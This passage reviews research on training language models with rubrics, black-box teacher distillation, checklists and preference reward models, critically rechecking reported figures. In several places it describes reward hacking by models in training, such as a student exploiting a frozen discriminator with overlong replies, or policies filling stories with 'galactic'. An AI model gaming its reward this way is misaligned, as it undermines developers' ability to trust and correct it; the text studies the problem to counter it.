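Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a score of 67.5, ten points higher than the run with half of the criteria dropped averaged late in training. Dropout is therefore most useful to developers who can't tell when the peak has passed.

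A simple calculation suggests why the method has a limited effect. Suppose two responses each lead their group by 5 points, one through a single criterion worth 5 and the other through five criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2.5. But at any given step, the single-criterion lead is either 5 or 0, while the broader lead is usually 2 or 3. Dropout therefore makes the reward for a narrow trick less steady without lowering its average relative to the reward for broad improvement. GRPO's division by the standard deviation complicates this slightly. Yang and colleagues offer the argument as motivation and do not claim to have established the mechanism.

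Some rubrics also contain several versions of the same requirement. If three criteria all require clear organisation, dropping each independently with a 50% chance removes all three only 12.5% of the time. *Block Dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, which removes the whole requirement 50% of the time. It raised the late score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across three policy sizes and both domains.

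Most of these figures come from single training runs. In the one repeated setting, a 4-billion-parameter policy in medicine, dropping half of the criteria gave a late score of 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in another, compared with 23.2 for the full rubric. The reported three-point gain therefore disappeared in the second run. The gains of six to seven points for the 8-billion-parameter policy in science are more convincing, but they also need repeating.

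## Can a rubric replace the teacher's probabilities?

On-policy distillation computes a loss for each token of the student's text from the probability that the teacher gives that token. Many leading models are available only through services that return text without these probabilities, so a developer who wants to use GPT-5 as the teacher can't compute the loss. Researchers call such a model a *black-box teacher*. The loss is also hard to compute when the teacher is public but splits text into tokens differently from the student.

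SFT on the teacher's responses needs only text, but it is off-policy. Without the teacher's probabilities, on-policy training needs another way to score the student's rollouts. In On-policy Verbal Distillation (OVD), the teacher rates every rollout. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) points out that these repeated calls to the teacher make training expensive.

### GAD: learning to tell the student from the teacher

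Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, collect the teacher's responses once and reuse them. Their method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), trains a second model, the *discriminator*, to tell the teacher's responses from the student's. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added output for a score, D. After a warm-up, training repeats four steps:

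1. The student writes eight responses to a prompt.
2. The discriminator scores each one.
3. GRPO updates the student, using D as the reward.
4. The discriminator updates to score the teacher's stored response above the student's, with the loss −ln sigmoid(D(teacher) − D(student)).

Step 4 uses the Bradley–Terry model, as an ordinary reward model does, but always treats the teacher's response as the preferred one. The discriminator also keeps learning as the student changes. When Ye and colleagues froze the discriminator, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps, writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens.

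In theory, the discriminator recovers much of what the missing probabilities would have provided. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, show that the ideal score for a response y is

D(y) = ln(teacher's probability of y / student's probability of y) + a constant for the prompt.

GRPO subtracts the group mean, which cancels the constant. The remaining log ratio equals the sum of the token advantages in ordinary on-policy distillation, so GAD targets the sequence-level reverse KL. However, GAD gives one number per response, and a real discriminator only approximates the ideal score.

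Ye and colleagues used about 200,000 prompts from a public chat dataset, LMSYS-Chat, with GPT-5-Chat as the teacher. GPT-4o rated each response and a reference answer, and the score is the response's share of the two ratings, so 50 means parity. Each cell gives the score on LMSYS-Chat, then the average on three other sets of prompts:

| Student | Before training | SFT | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 / 46.0 | 47.5 / 46.2 | 48.9 / 47.9 |
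| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 / 48.3 | 49.2 / 48.3 | 50.8 / 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 / 49.5 | 50.6 / 49.1 | 52.1 / 51.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 / 47.6 | 49.7 / 48.4 | 50.3 / 49.5 |

GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7 and 49.8. The paper concludes that the 14-billion-parameter student became comparable to its teacher, but on the three other sets that student was within 0.3 points of GPT-5-Chat before any training. The scale barely separated the two models to begin with, so it can't show that the student caught up. The GAD student's responses on LMSYS-Chat were also 36% longer than before training, and judges often favour longer responses. However, in almost all comparisons, human annotators chose GAD's responses more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time.

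Ma and colleagues reran GAD on the released data with three other judges. The table shows how many points GAD scored above SFT, averaged over the four sets of prompts:

| Judge | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (original paper) | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.9 | 1.7 |

The gain held up for Llama but nearly vanished for Qwen under two of the judges. The Qwen rerun had fewer than half as many GAD updates as the original, which may explain part of the difference. Ma and colleagues were also testing an improvement of their own, in which half of the discriminator's training examples come from earlier versions of the student. This change keeps the discriminator from forgetting mistakes that the student has only temporarily stopped making, and added 1.0 to 2.0 points to GAD's averages.

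### ROPD: the teacher writes a rubric

A discriminator's score gives no reasons. Fang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-based On-policy Distillation*, replace it with a rubric. Their method, ROPD, handles each prompt as follows:

1. The teacher writes four answers and the student writes eight rollouts.
2. A model reads all twelve, labelled as teacher or student, and writes one rubric with 4 to 12 criteria, each weighted from 1 to 5.
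3. A grader, which doesn't know who wrote a response, decides whether it meets each criterion.
4. A program divides the weight of the criteria met by the total weight.
5. GRPO updates the student, using the result as the reward.

In most of the experiments, the teacher also writes the rubric and does the grading. It is told to write criteria that most teacher answers meet and most student rollouts fail. The criteria must not reward the teacher's wording or a match with its final answer, and the rubric must accept other valid methods. This is a form of contrastive generation in which the worse responses come from the student's current policy, so the criteria can change as the student's weaknesses change.

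In one example, the problem is to find every n for which n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 is divisible by 2024. The first three terms factor into n(n + 1)(n + 2), which is always even, so the whole expression is odd and never divisible by 2024. Rollout A has the right conclusion but leaves out the parity argument. Rollout C contains a made-up derivation and gives 337 as the answer.

| Criterion | Weight | Rollout A | Rollout C |
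|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an explicit final answer | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Identifies the parity obstruction | 5 | No | No |
| Factors the expression correctly | 4 | Yes | No |
| Argues coherently, step by step | 5 | Yes | No |
| Contains no invented or guessed numbers | 3 | Yes | No |
| Rubric score | | 17/22 = 0.77 | 5/22 = 0.23 |
| Single overall score | | 0.70 | 0.55 |

Fang and colleagues attribute ROPD's success partly to this wider gap (0.54 against 0.15). But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so in a group of just these two rollouts, both scoring methods would give advantages of +1 and −1. A wider gap helps only if the grader's random errors don't grow in proportion, or if the rubric changes the order or relative spacing of responses in a larger group. One criterion in the example is also weak, because it gives C five points for explicitly stating a wrong answer.

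### The matched comparison

To compare ROPD with ordinary on-policy distillation, Fang and colleagues used a teacher whose probabilities were available, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and hid them from ROPD. The student was Qwen3-4B, and the training prompts were the mathematics problems from *DAPO*. The average covers AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and two rounds of another American competition, HMMT:

| | Teacher's output used | AIME 2024 | Average of four tests |
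|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 24.2% | 15.6% |
| SFT | Text | 26.7% | 17.3% |
| On-policy distillation | Probabilities | 47.9% | 32.8% |
| ExOPD | Probabilities | 50.7% | 35.3% |
| ROPD | Text | 63.3% | 45.9% |
| Teacher | – | 76.3% | 56.5% |

ROPD closed 74% of the gap to the teacher, compared with 42% for on-policy distillation. ROPD also matched on-policy distillation's best AIME 2024 score after 1,600 training prompts, while on-policy distillation took 15,400 to reach it.

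The saving in time was smaller than the saving in updates because writing and applying rubrics takes extra work. Reaching that score took 5.5 hours with ROPD and 34.4 hours with on-policy distillation, or about 6.6 and 4.3 minutes per update. One pass over *DAPO*'s 17,000 problems requires 68,000 teacher answers, 17,000 rubrics and 136,000 gradings. Developers can collect the teacher's answers in advance, but the rubrics and gradings depend on the current rollouts, so those calls have to happen during training, and the developer pays for each one if the teacher is proprietary.

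The comparison favours ROPD in at least one respect, because the teacher is a larger model from the student's own family, and such teachers often work poorly in ordinary on-policy distillation. Using a reinforcement-trained version of the student instead might have narrowed the difference. The paper also reports a single learning rate for its reinforcement-learning methods, although the best setting may differ between them. When Xie and colleagues retuned other published comparisons, most of the reported advantages shrank sharply.

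The experiment also omits a more important baseline, a student trained with GRPO on the known answers. Every *DAPO* problem comes with an answer that a program can check with very little compute. ROPD's grader is a strong mathematical model, so it may partly be checking the same answers with more compute. Without that baseline, the experiment can't show whether the rubrics added anything to ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

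### How much comes from the rubric?

Another set of experiments used GPT-5.2 as a black-box teacher and included a simpler alternative, in which the teacher rates each rollout directly without a rubric. The science and medicine scores come from students trained on about 20,000 prompts in those fields:

| | Four mathematics tests | GPQA-Diamond (science) | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.6 | 35.7 | 83.3 |
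| Direct ratings by the teacher | 46.7 | 36.3 | 84.5 |
| ROPD | 49.3 | 36.5 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.3 | 78.7 | 92.8 |

Direct ratings account for 92% of ROPD's gain in mathematics. The rubric adds 2.6 points, but part of that may be noise or selection bias, because Fang and colleagues reported the same AIME 2024 score they had used to choose the checkpoint. GAD reached only 19.5 in mathematics. A discriminator the size of the student can probably recognise GPT-5.2's style more easily than it can check a solution.

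The ablations show that the way the rubric is written matters. These scores are for AIME 2024, where direct ratings reached 62.5%:

| Version of ROPD | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 65.0% |
| Grader knows which responses are the teacher's | 61.8% |
| Separate rubric for each student rollout | 61.3% |
| One teacher answer instead of four | 47.1% |

A rubric drawn from only one teacher answer did far worse than no rubric. Fang and colleagues explain that its criteria tend to describe one path to the solution. Tkachenko and colleagues found the same problem with criteria drawn from a single expert's answer. Four answers make it easier to see which features a good solution needs.

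Fang and colleagues also say that the grader needs to see the teacher's answers, without labels, to judge how difficult a problem is. But in their published instructions, the grader sees only one response at a time, so it's unclear how a teacher's answer could affect the grading of a student's.

Outside mathematics, ROPD improved the student only slightly. On GPQA-Diamond, it closed 2% of the gap between the student and GPT-5.2. On HealthBench, it closed 17%, but the student's starting score of 83.3 is higher than GPT-5's score in *RubricHub*'s comparison, so the two papers must have scored the benchmark differently. Instruction following hardly changed. ROPD's large gains are all on tasks with a checkable answer, but rubrics are most useful for tasks without one.

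ROPD also did little for a weaker student from another family. With GPT-5.2 as the teacher, Gemma-3-4B's average in mathematics rose from 6.9% to 8.4%. The paper highlights a relative gain of 50% on AIME 2024, from 6.7% to 10.0%, which is equivalent to one more problem out of 30. ROPD can be used with any pair of models because it exchanges only text, but this result doesn't show that it works well with every pair.

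### Which score tracks correctness?

Fang and colleagues argue that ROPD performs better because rubric scores, unlike the teacher's probabilities, track correctness. They measure this with the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They report an AUC of 0.90 for the rubric and 0.35 for the teacher's likelihood, meaning the average log-probability per token that the teacher gives the rollout. An AUC of 0.35 means that the teacher usually gives the incorrect rollout in such a pair the higher likelihood.

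The 0.35 comes only from rollouts by students trained with ROPD. The full results, from 3,120 rollouts on AIME 2024, look different. The last two columns show how often each score would have pushed a rollout in the wrong direction when compared with the other rollouts for the same problem:

| Who wrote the rollouts | AUC, rubric | AUC, likelihood | Wrong direction, rubric | Wrong direction, likelihood |
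|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 0.86 | 0.66 | 25% | 47% |
| Student in on-policy distillation | 0.88 | 0.52 | 20% | 50% |
| Student in ROPD | 0.90 | 0.35 | 15% | 60% |

On the untrained student's rollouts, the teacher assigned a higher likelihood to correct answers than to incorrect ones more often than not. The AUC of 0.35 also pools five checkpoints from a run in which accuracy rose from 44% to 63% while the teacher's average log-likelihood fell from −0.34 to −0.43. Later rollouts were therefore more often correct and less likely under the teacher, which lowers the pooled AUC even if correctness and likelihood are unrelated within each checkpoint.

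The paper's claim holds up better in comparisons between rollouts for the same problem, which avoid some of this distortion. Likelihood was close to chance for the first two students and somewhat worse for the third, while the rubric was right at least 75% of the time. Much of the 0.66 probably comes from easy problems, where responses are both correct and predictable.

Likelihood isn't the reward in on-policy distillation, however. That reward is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. Suppose (with invented figures) that the averages per token are:

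| | Teacher | Student | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rollout | −0.43 | −0.40 | −0.03 |
| Incorrect rollout | −0.34 | −0.24 | −0.10 |

The teacher assigns a higher probability to the incorrect rollout than to the correct one, perhaps because the incorrect one is repetitive, but the student assigns the incorrect rollout an even higher probability than the teacher does. The actual reward favours the correct rollout despite its lower likelihood.

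Li and colleagues found a correlation for this difference, with an AUC of 0.75, even for a teacher that failed to improve its student. This doesn't contradict Fang and colleagues' 0.35, which measures another quantity. The two studies also used different models and problems, so the figures aren't directly comparable. On-policy distillation applies its scores token by token, so its success depends on more than how well they rank whole rollouts. ROPD gives GRPO only one score per rollout, so accuracy within a group matters much more for ROPD.

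### Is it still distillation?

GAD is distillation in the usual sense, because its ideal reward is the same for all responses only when the student's distribution matches the teacher's. ROPD does not aim for this match. A student can get the maximum reward with text the teacher would never write, and the probability the teacher assigned to the student's responses fell during training as accuracy rose. ROPD is better described as rubric-based reinforcement learning in which the teacher writes the criteria and usually grades the responses. The student learns from the teacher's answers only through the information about them in the criteria.

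ROPD doesn't depend on the teacher and student predicting similar tokens, and it doesn't inherently limit the student to the teacher's level. On AIME 2025, a student allowed to reason at length scored 68.8% against GPT-5.2's 67.1%, a lead of about half a problem. But ROPD's rubrics can omit relevant criteria, and the policy can learn to exploit the grader. Fang and colleagues found such exploitation in under 2% of rollouts, mostly early in training, but their runs lasted only about 500 to 600 updates.

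The teacher may not even be needed to write the rubrics and grade with them. Fang and colleagues report that using another model for both tasks made little difference. A replication could have the student's own starting model write the rubrics, with and without the teacher's answers, to measure what those answers contribute. It would also need a GRPO run with known answers, separately tuned learning rates, repeated runs, and checkpoints chosen on problems outside the reported tests. The raw results would also help, since the paper's account of its evaluation seems incomplete. With 16 attempts at each of 30 problems, no whole number of correct answers gives the reported 55.93% on AIME 2025.

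ROPD would be more useful for tasks such as medical advice or research reports, where no program can compute the reward and even an expensive rubric could be worth using. Replicating the mathematics results would not test it on these tasks. A convincing test would compare ROPD with direct ratings by the same teacher and have human experts, not the teacher, judge the responses without the rubric.

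## What is gained and lost against learning from preferences?

Suppose two responses to a question about chest pain both leave out when to call an ambulance, and one is easier to read. A rater comparing them will probably choose the more readable one, and a reward model fitted to that choice learns to score it higher. A rubric grader marks both as failing the ambulance criterion. A teacher scores every token of both responses, but its scores don't identify the missing advice.

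### What one judgement contains

A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, and less if raters are unreliable. If they pick the better response 75% of the time, each choice provides 0.19 bits about which one is better. A rubric with ten yes-or-no criteria provides up to ten bits per response, but adding up the verdicts with equal weights leaves eleven possible scores, which carry at most 3.5 bits. In on-policy distillation, the teacher provides a number for every token in the response.

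These figures describe the labels rather than the policy's training signal. A reward model learns from many thousands of choices, then scores new responses without further labels. In GRPO, the policy therefore gets one number per response from a reward model, as it usually does from a rubric. The extra detail in a rubric mostly benefits developers, who can read the verdict on each criterion.

Preferences also contain no information about absolute quality. Only the gaps between scores for the same prompt matter, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt changes no predicted preference. A reward of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another is therefore not evidence that the first response is better. This does no harm in GRPO, which subtracts the group mean anyway, but it is a problem for a developer who wants to keep only responses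 above a fixed standard, for instance to build an SFT dataset. In the chest pain example, GRPO learns nothing from the ambulance criterion if every rollout fails it, but a developer reading the rubric verdicts would see the failure.

### Whose judgement is it?

Preference datasets usually pool the choices of many people, and a single score can't always represent them. Suppose three raters rank the same three responses differently:

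| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | C |
| Rater 2 | B | C | A |
| Rater 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a two-thirds preference corresponds to a gap of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 between scores. A would have to score 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, even though each rater is consistent.

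*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) analyses a cycle with these proportions and shows that a reward model's error has two parts. One comes from treating different responses as the same, and shrinks as the model represents responses in more detail. The other comes from cycles, and tends to grow with that detail because the model can then distinguish more of the responses that raters disagree about. DPO has the same problem. In the paper's experiments, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Many disagreements between raters don't form cycles, so how much this matters in practice depends on how often they do.

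A weighted rubric can't produce a preference cycle because each response gets one total. If the three raters differ because they value brevity, completeness and tone differently, the rubric's author has already settled their disagreement by choosing the weights. But anyone can read those weights and object to them, which is much harder with the parameters of a reward model.

People can also disagree when they apply written criteria. Physicians often disagreed about HealthBench criteria, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when they rated responses with a shared rubric. A teacher model's scores reflect its developers' choices, along with any traits they did not intend.

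### Checklists against reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, compared the two signals on the same instructions with the same training method. Their checklists are rubrics of yes-or-no questions:

1. Four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, responded to 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
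2. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read these responses and listed the ways a response to each instruction could fail, with a weight from 0 to 100 for each item.
3. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two new responses to each instruction. The 72B model scored them from 0 to 100 on every item, 25 times over, and the team averaged the scores. If a program could also check the item, such as the presence of a required word, its result was averaged with the model's.
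4. The team combined the item scores by weight and kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item. DPO then trained the policy to prefer the higher-scoring response in each pair.

The policy therefore learned from preferences derived from the checklists, so the experiment compares ways of labelling pairs. In early runs, the policy sometimes learned to write an overview of a response instead of the response itself. Viswanathan and colleagues countered this by adding to every checklist a requirement that the response answer directly and contain no off-topic material.

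For comparison, two highly ranked reward models labelled pairs in the same way: a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters and ArmoRM with 8 billion. The 72B model also labelled pairs without a checklist. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether responses meet explicit requirements. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use more general requests, and the scores here include corrections for style and length, respectively:

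| Pairs labelled by | IFEval (strict) | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| 72B model, no checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| 72B model with checklists | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

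Checklists did best on all three tests of explicit requirements, but some of the margins were small. On IFEval, they only avoided the decline that the other labels caused, although more lenient scoring shows a gain of 2.3 points. On InFoBench, they beat ArmoRM by 0.6 points. Skywork did better on both tests of general requests, and its lead on AlpacaEval was larger without the length correction, at 44.8 to 36.2. At least for these models, the claim in the paper's title holds for instructions with explicit requirements but not for general conversation.

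On FollowBench, checklists helped most with "content" constraints, which limit what a valid answer can be about. One example is a question about how economic data might affect an interest-rate decision, with the added requirement that the answer consider inflation. Checklists raised the score from 60.0 to 66.4, while Skywork lowered it to 52.8. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that checklists lead the policy to attend to the whole instruction.

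The scores for individual responses show the same pattern. For the prompt "make a sentence with 'dense'", Skywork gave two good sentences 33.1 and 8.0, while the checklist gave them 97.3 and 96.6. Without a checklist, the 72B model gave full marks to both a correct Spanish translation and a string of nonsense in several languages.

The checklists helped less when the 72B model wrote them from the instruction alone, without seeing any responses. The gain on FollowBench fell from 3.9 points to 1.4, and the strict IFEval score dropped to 69.5. With a pretrained model as the policy, checklist training raised the FollowBench score from 38.8 to 51.7, but SFT on WildChat conversations raised it further, to 55.8.

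The comparison doesn't hold compute fixed. The checklist judge was far larger than either reward model and scored every item 25 times. Grading took 92 hours on eight H100 GPUs, while training each policy took about three hours. Using five scores per item cut grading to 40 hours and kept much of the benefit, though the FollowBench gains became less consistent. The fairer comparison is with the same 72B model judging without checklists, and using checklists did better on all five tests. This shows that checklists improve a large judge, but not whether they would beat a reward model of the same size.

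Skywork was also better than the checklists at predicting human preferences. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, it chose the preferred response on 89.9% of difficult chat prompts and 93.0% of safety prompts, compared with 80.7% and 71.4% for the checklists. Predicting preferences well evidently doesn't guarantee good training, just as agreement with frontier models poorly predicted which rubric grader would train the best policy. The checklists' low safety score is a reason not to use them in place of safety training.

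Reward models have since improved. *Open Rubric System* (2026) compares a rubric-based judge with the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 on four tests of agreement with human preferences. The rubric judge, which uses a 235-billion-parameter model, averaged 89.4, a lead of 5.1 points. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can ignore length and style, it led by only 0.2 points (93.0 against 92.8). On that test, then, a good scalar reward model can now resist such biases about as well as a rubric. The four tests measure only judging, so they don't show which signal would train the better policy.

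### Over-optimisation and its repairs

A reward model is most reliable on responses like those its raters compared, and optimisation moves the policy away from such responses. Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2022. According to Dong and colleagues' summary, the reward model's score and true quality diverge smoothly as optimisation pressure increases. This over-optimisation became a standard argument for replacing preference reward models, but a fair comparison has to include the fixes researchers have since developed.

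Baldo and colleagues, most of whom work at the health company Sword Health, add written penalties during training. In their method, Dynalize, the reward is

reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply.

Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent rollouts with their scores and looks for bad behaviors that the reward model seems to encourage. It can add one penalty at a time. A smaller model checks every rollout against the current list, and the program drops penalties that no rollout triggers any more. This runs alongside training, so training doesn't pause for new penalties.

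They trained a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps on two tasks. For counselling, the reward model came from psychologists' preferences, and for fiction, from readers' preferences between stories. Separate benchmarks measured quality:

| | Counselling: peak | Counselling: late | Fiction: peak | Fiction: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
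| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

When training used the reward model alone, its score kept rising while quality fell. About 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Penalties slowed the decline and raised peak quality, so they did more than help the developers decide when to stop. Retraining the reward model on the faults that Dynalize had found did not prevent exploitation. The counselling prompts and reward model are private, which makes the counselling results hard to replicate.

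Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, change the reward model itself. An ordinary reward model computes its score from thousands of internal features, any of which can count for or against a response. Their version uses

r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K,

where θ_k is how strongly a response shows factor k and Φ_k is how much that factor counts across all responses. Neither can be negative, and training pushes most of them towards zero, which should remove factors that predict preferences only by accident. The model also treats both as uncertain quantities instead of fixed numbers.

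A small version, built on a model with 2 billion parameters, was tested on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse response is longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and score fell from 0.488 to 0.123, but reducing this bias did not teach the model to recognise the better response. The published overall, normal and easy scores imply that it chose the better response on about 36% of hard pairs, compared with 33.6% for the ordinary model and 50% for guessing.

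Two experts compared 50 pairs of responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after it was trained with a larger version of the new Bayesian reward model. On average, they preferred the trained model's response 51% of the time and the original's 31%, with 18% ties. The comparison shows that training helped, but not that the Bayesian reward model helped more than an ordinary one would have.

In the runs with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, rubric rewards also rose while quality fell, so switching to rubrics doesn't avoid over-optimisation. Baldo and colleagues' results suggest that a reward model with penalties can support longer training than a reward model alone, but their main comparison doesn't include rubric rewards.

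### Qualities that people recognise but can't list

Baldo and colleagues defend preference models, arguing that they can encode information that is hard to write down. A counsellor may recognise that a reply sounds rehearsed without being able to state what separates it from a sincere one. A rater can also mark down a fault that no one anticipated, whereas a rubric can penalise only what its author listed. This problem appeared in the RubricHub experiments, where judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

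Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, provide some of the strongest evidence for this view. They trace the idea to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people compare two things more reliably than they assign a value to one. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write responses to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. Practising lawyers then scored responses with expert-written rubrics and also compared responses in pairs.

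The ranking from pairwise choices had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for the ranking from rubric scores. Choosing also took less than half as long as scoring. Language models used as judges showed the same pattern.

The difference per judgement was smaller. Pairwise choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, and rubric scores 54.2%. With about 50 judgements of each kind per task, this modest advantage adds up to a large one in the final ranking. The result also depends on the particular rubrics. Harvey, a legal AI company, compiled them in 2024, and a newer model's responses may meet most of their criteria at all three levels. The criteria would then fail to separate good responses from excellent ones, which is the weakness that *Chasing the Tail* addresses. The experiment tests only evaluation, so it doesn't show that a policy trained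 on the lawyers' choices would write better.

Raters' choices help in training only if a reward model can learn what the raters noticed. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tests this on 1,800 pairs of creative writing samples in English and Chinese, selected to exclude factual errors, poor grammar and large differences in length. Four scalar reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%.

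Reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing did better than scalar reward models. The paper highlights a score of 81.8%, which is the English score of the best of three such reasoning models. The three average about 65% across both languages, and a later paper reports 59.8% for the same best model on this benchmark. The scalar average is also uncertain, because two of the four scalar models have identical English scores in seven of eight genres, which suggests a copying error.

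So reward models trained on general preferences may mostly have learned to spot mistakes. They can learn more about writing when trained on writing preferences. *UniCreative* (2026) reports agreement of about 78% for leading scalar models on a creative-writing benchmark, compared with 73.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 80.7% for a preference-trained judge that writes its own criteria before comparing two texts. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 52.7%, which comes from a different benchmark.

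The raters in *Beyond Correctness* trained for eight hours on a shared rubric and then scored each text from 0 to 3 for qualities such as originality and style. Quality in writing is evidently not all tacit, since people could describe part of it in a rubric, though the scores may still reflect things the rubric didn't mention. The reward model behind the "galactic" stories had learned from human choices between stories, but a policy trained on it still converged on one theme. Each rater sees only two stories at a time, so they can't tell that a theme appears in every story. A written rubric can include a penalty for that theme.

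### Learning the criteria from preferences

If raters' choices contain information that nobody has written down, a model can try to turn it into criteria. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) tested online elicitation, which starts with human-written rubrics and adds such criteria during training. The human rubrics alone trained better policies than a judge's overall scores did on every benchmark. The added criteria improved results further and worked better than criteria drawn from one response at a time.

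Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, use recorded preferences to train both the model that writes a rubric and the model that applies it. Their method, Rubric-ARM, has a generator, which reads only the prompt and writes criteria, and a judge, which uses them to choose between two responses. Both start from Qwen3-8B and first learn from synthetic examples by SFT. Two kinds of training then alternate:

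1. With the generator fixed, GRPO rewards the judge when it chooses the response that the dataset records as preferred. A smaller reward encourages it to address every criterion.
2. With the judge fixed, GRPO rewards the generator when its rubric leads the judge to the recorded choice.

No one has to label a rubric as good or bad. Training the generator before the judge instead of after it lowered average accuracy from 74.8% to 72.4%, probably because an untrained judge gives the generator unreliable feedback.

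One prompt describes the suffering that wars cause, then asks whether a thumb war is violent. Rubric-ARM's first criterion requires the response to address thumb wars directly, and its judge chose correctly. Of two other judges, one wrongly preferred a response about armed conflict and the other reached no decision.

Across ten tests of judging, Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8%, compared with 70.1% for the earlier OpenRubrics model and 58.9% for an untrained Qwen3-8B that wrote and applied its own rubrics. After DPO on pairs labelled by Rubric-ARM, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 76.0 on IFEval, 59.5 on Arena-Hard and 42.5 on AlpacaEval, measured as in the table above. These scores are higher than those from Skywork and the checklists, so criteria learned from preferences can combine much of what each does well. However, Xu and colleagues copied many of the baseline scores from earlier papers. In their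 own InFoBench evaluation, the checklist model scored 81.5, below the published 84.1.

On creative tasks in WildBench, a test built from real user requests, the same policy improved from 50.1 to 57.3 after several rounds of DPO with Rubric-ARM. Checklists reached 51.9, and OpenRubrics, which also derives its criteria from preferences, reached 57.0. This suggests that preferences contain information about writing that checklists miss, though the methods also use different judges. On another creative-writing benchmark, Rubric-ARM scored 39.3 and the *Rubrics as Rewards* method scored 38.8, a difference too small to rank them.

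Reinforcement learning requires more computation with pairwise judging. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) points out that comparing N responses with one another takes on the order of N² calls to the judge. Sixteen rollouts make 120 pairs, or 240 calls if each pair is judged in both orders to cancel any bias towards the first response. Rubric-ARM compares each rollout with only one reference response from the policy, which takes 32 calls in both orders. The reward can then only be 0, ½ or 1, so many rollouts in a group will tie. Even so, GRPO with Rubric-ARM raised the average over three benchmarks from 46.8 to 55.4, while a reasoning reward model called RM-R1 raised it to 52.3.

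Rubric-ARM's criteria are readable, but like other criteria drawn from preferences, they may lead to the recorded choice for the wrong reason.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, combine the signals inside one reward model. A shared language model feeds two outputs. One gives a single score and learns from pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The other learns to predict ratings of separate attributes, such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity, which work much like a fixed rubric. Training adds the two losses:

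loss = −ln sigmoid(r_preferred − r_rejected) + squared error of the attribute ratings.

The squared error pushes the shared model to represent distinctions that a simple choice doesn't require. The pairs also help, because they are much easier to collect than attribute ratings.

To test for over-optimisation, the team had a 2-billion-parameter model write n responses to each prompt, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and had a separate "gold" reward model score it. The prompts came from a different source than the reward model's training data. Choosing the best of n responses gives a KL divergence from the original model of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5 nats for n = 405. The joint model had a higher gold score than all the baselines, both in this test and in reinforcement learning, while two earlier fixes each fell behind in one of the two tests.

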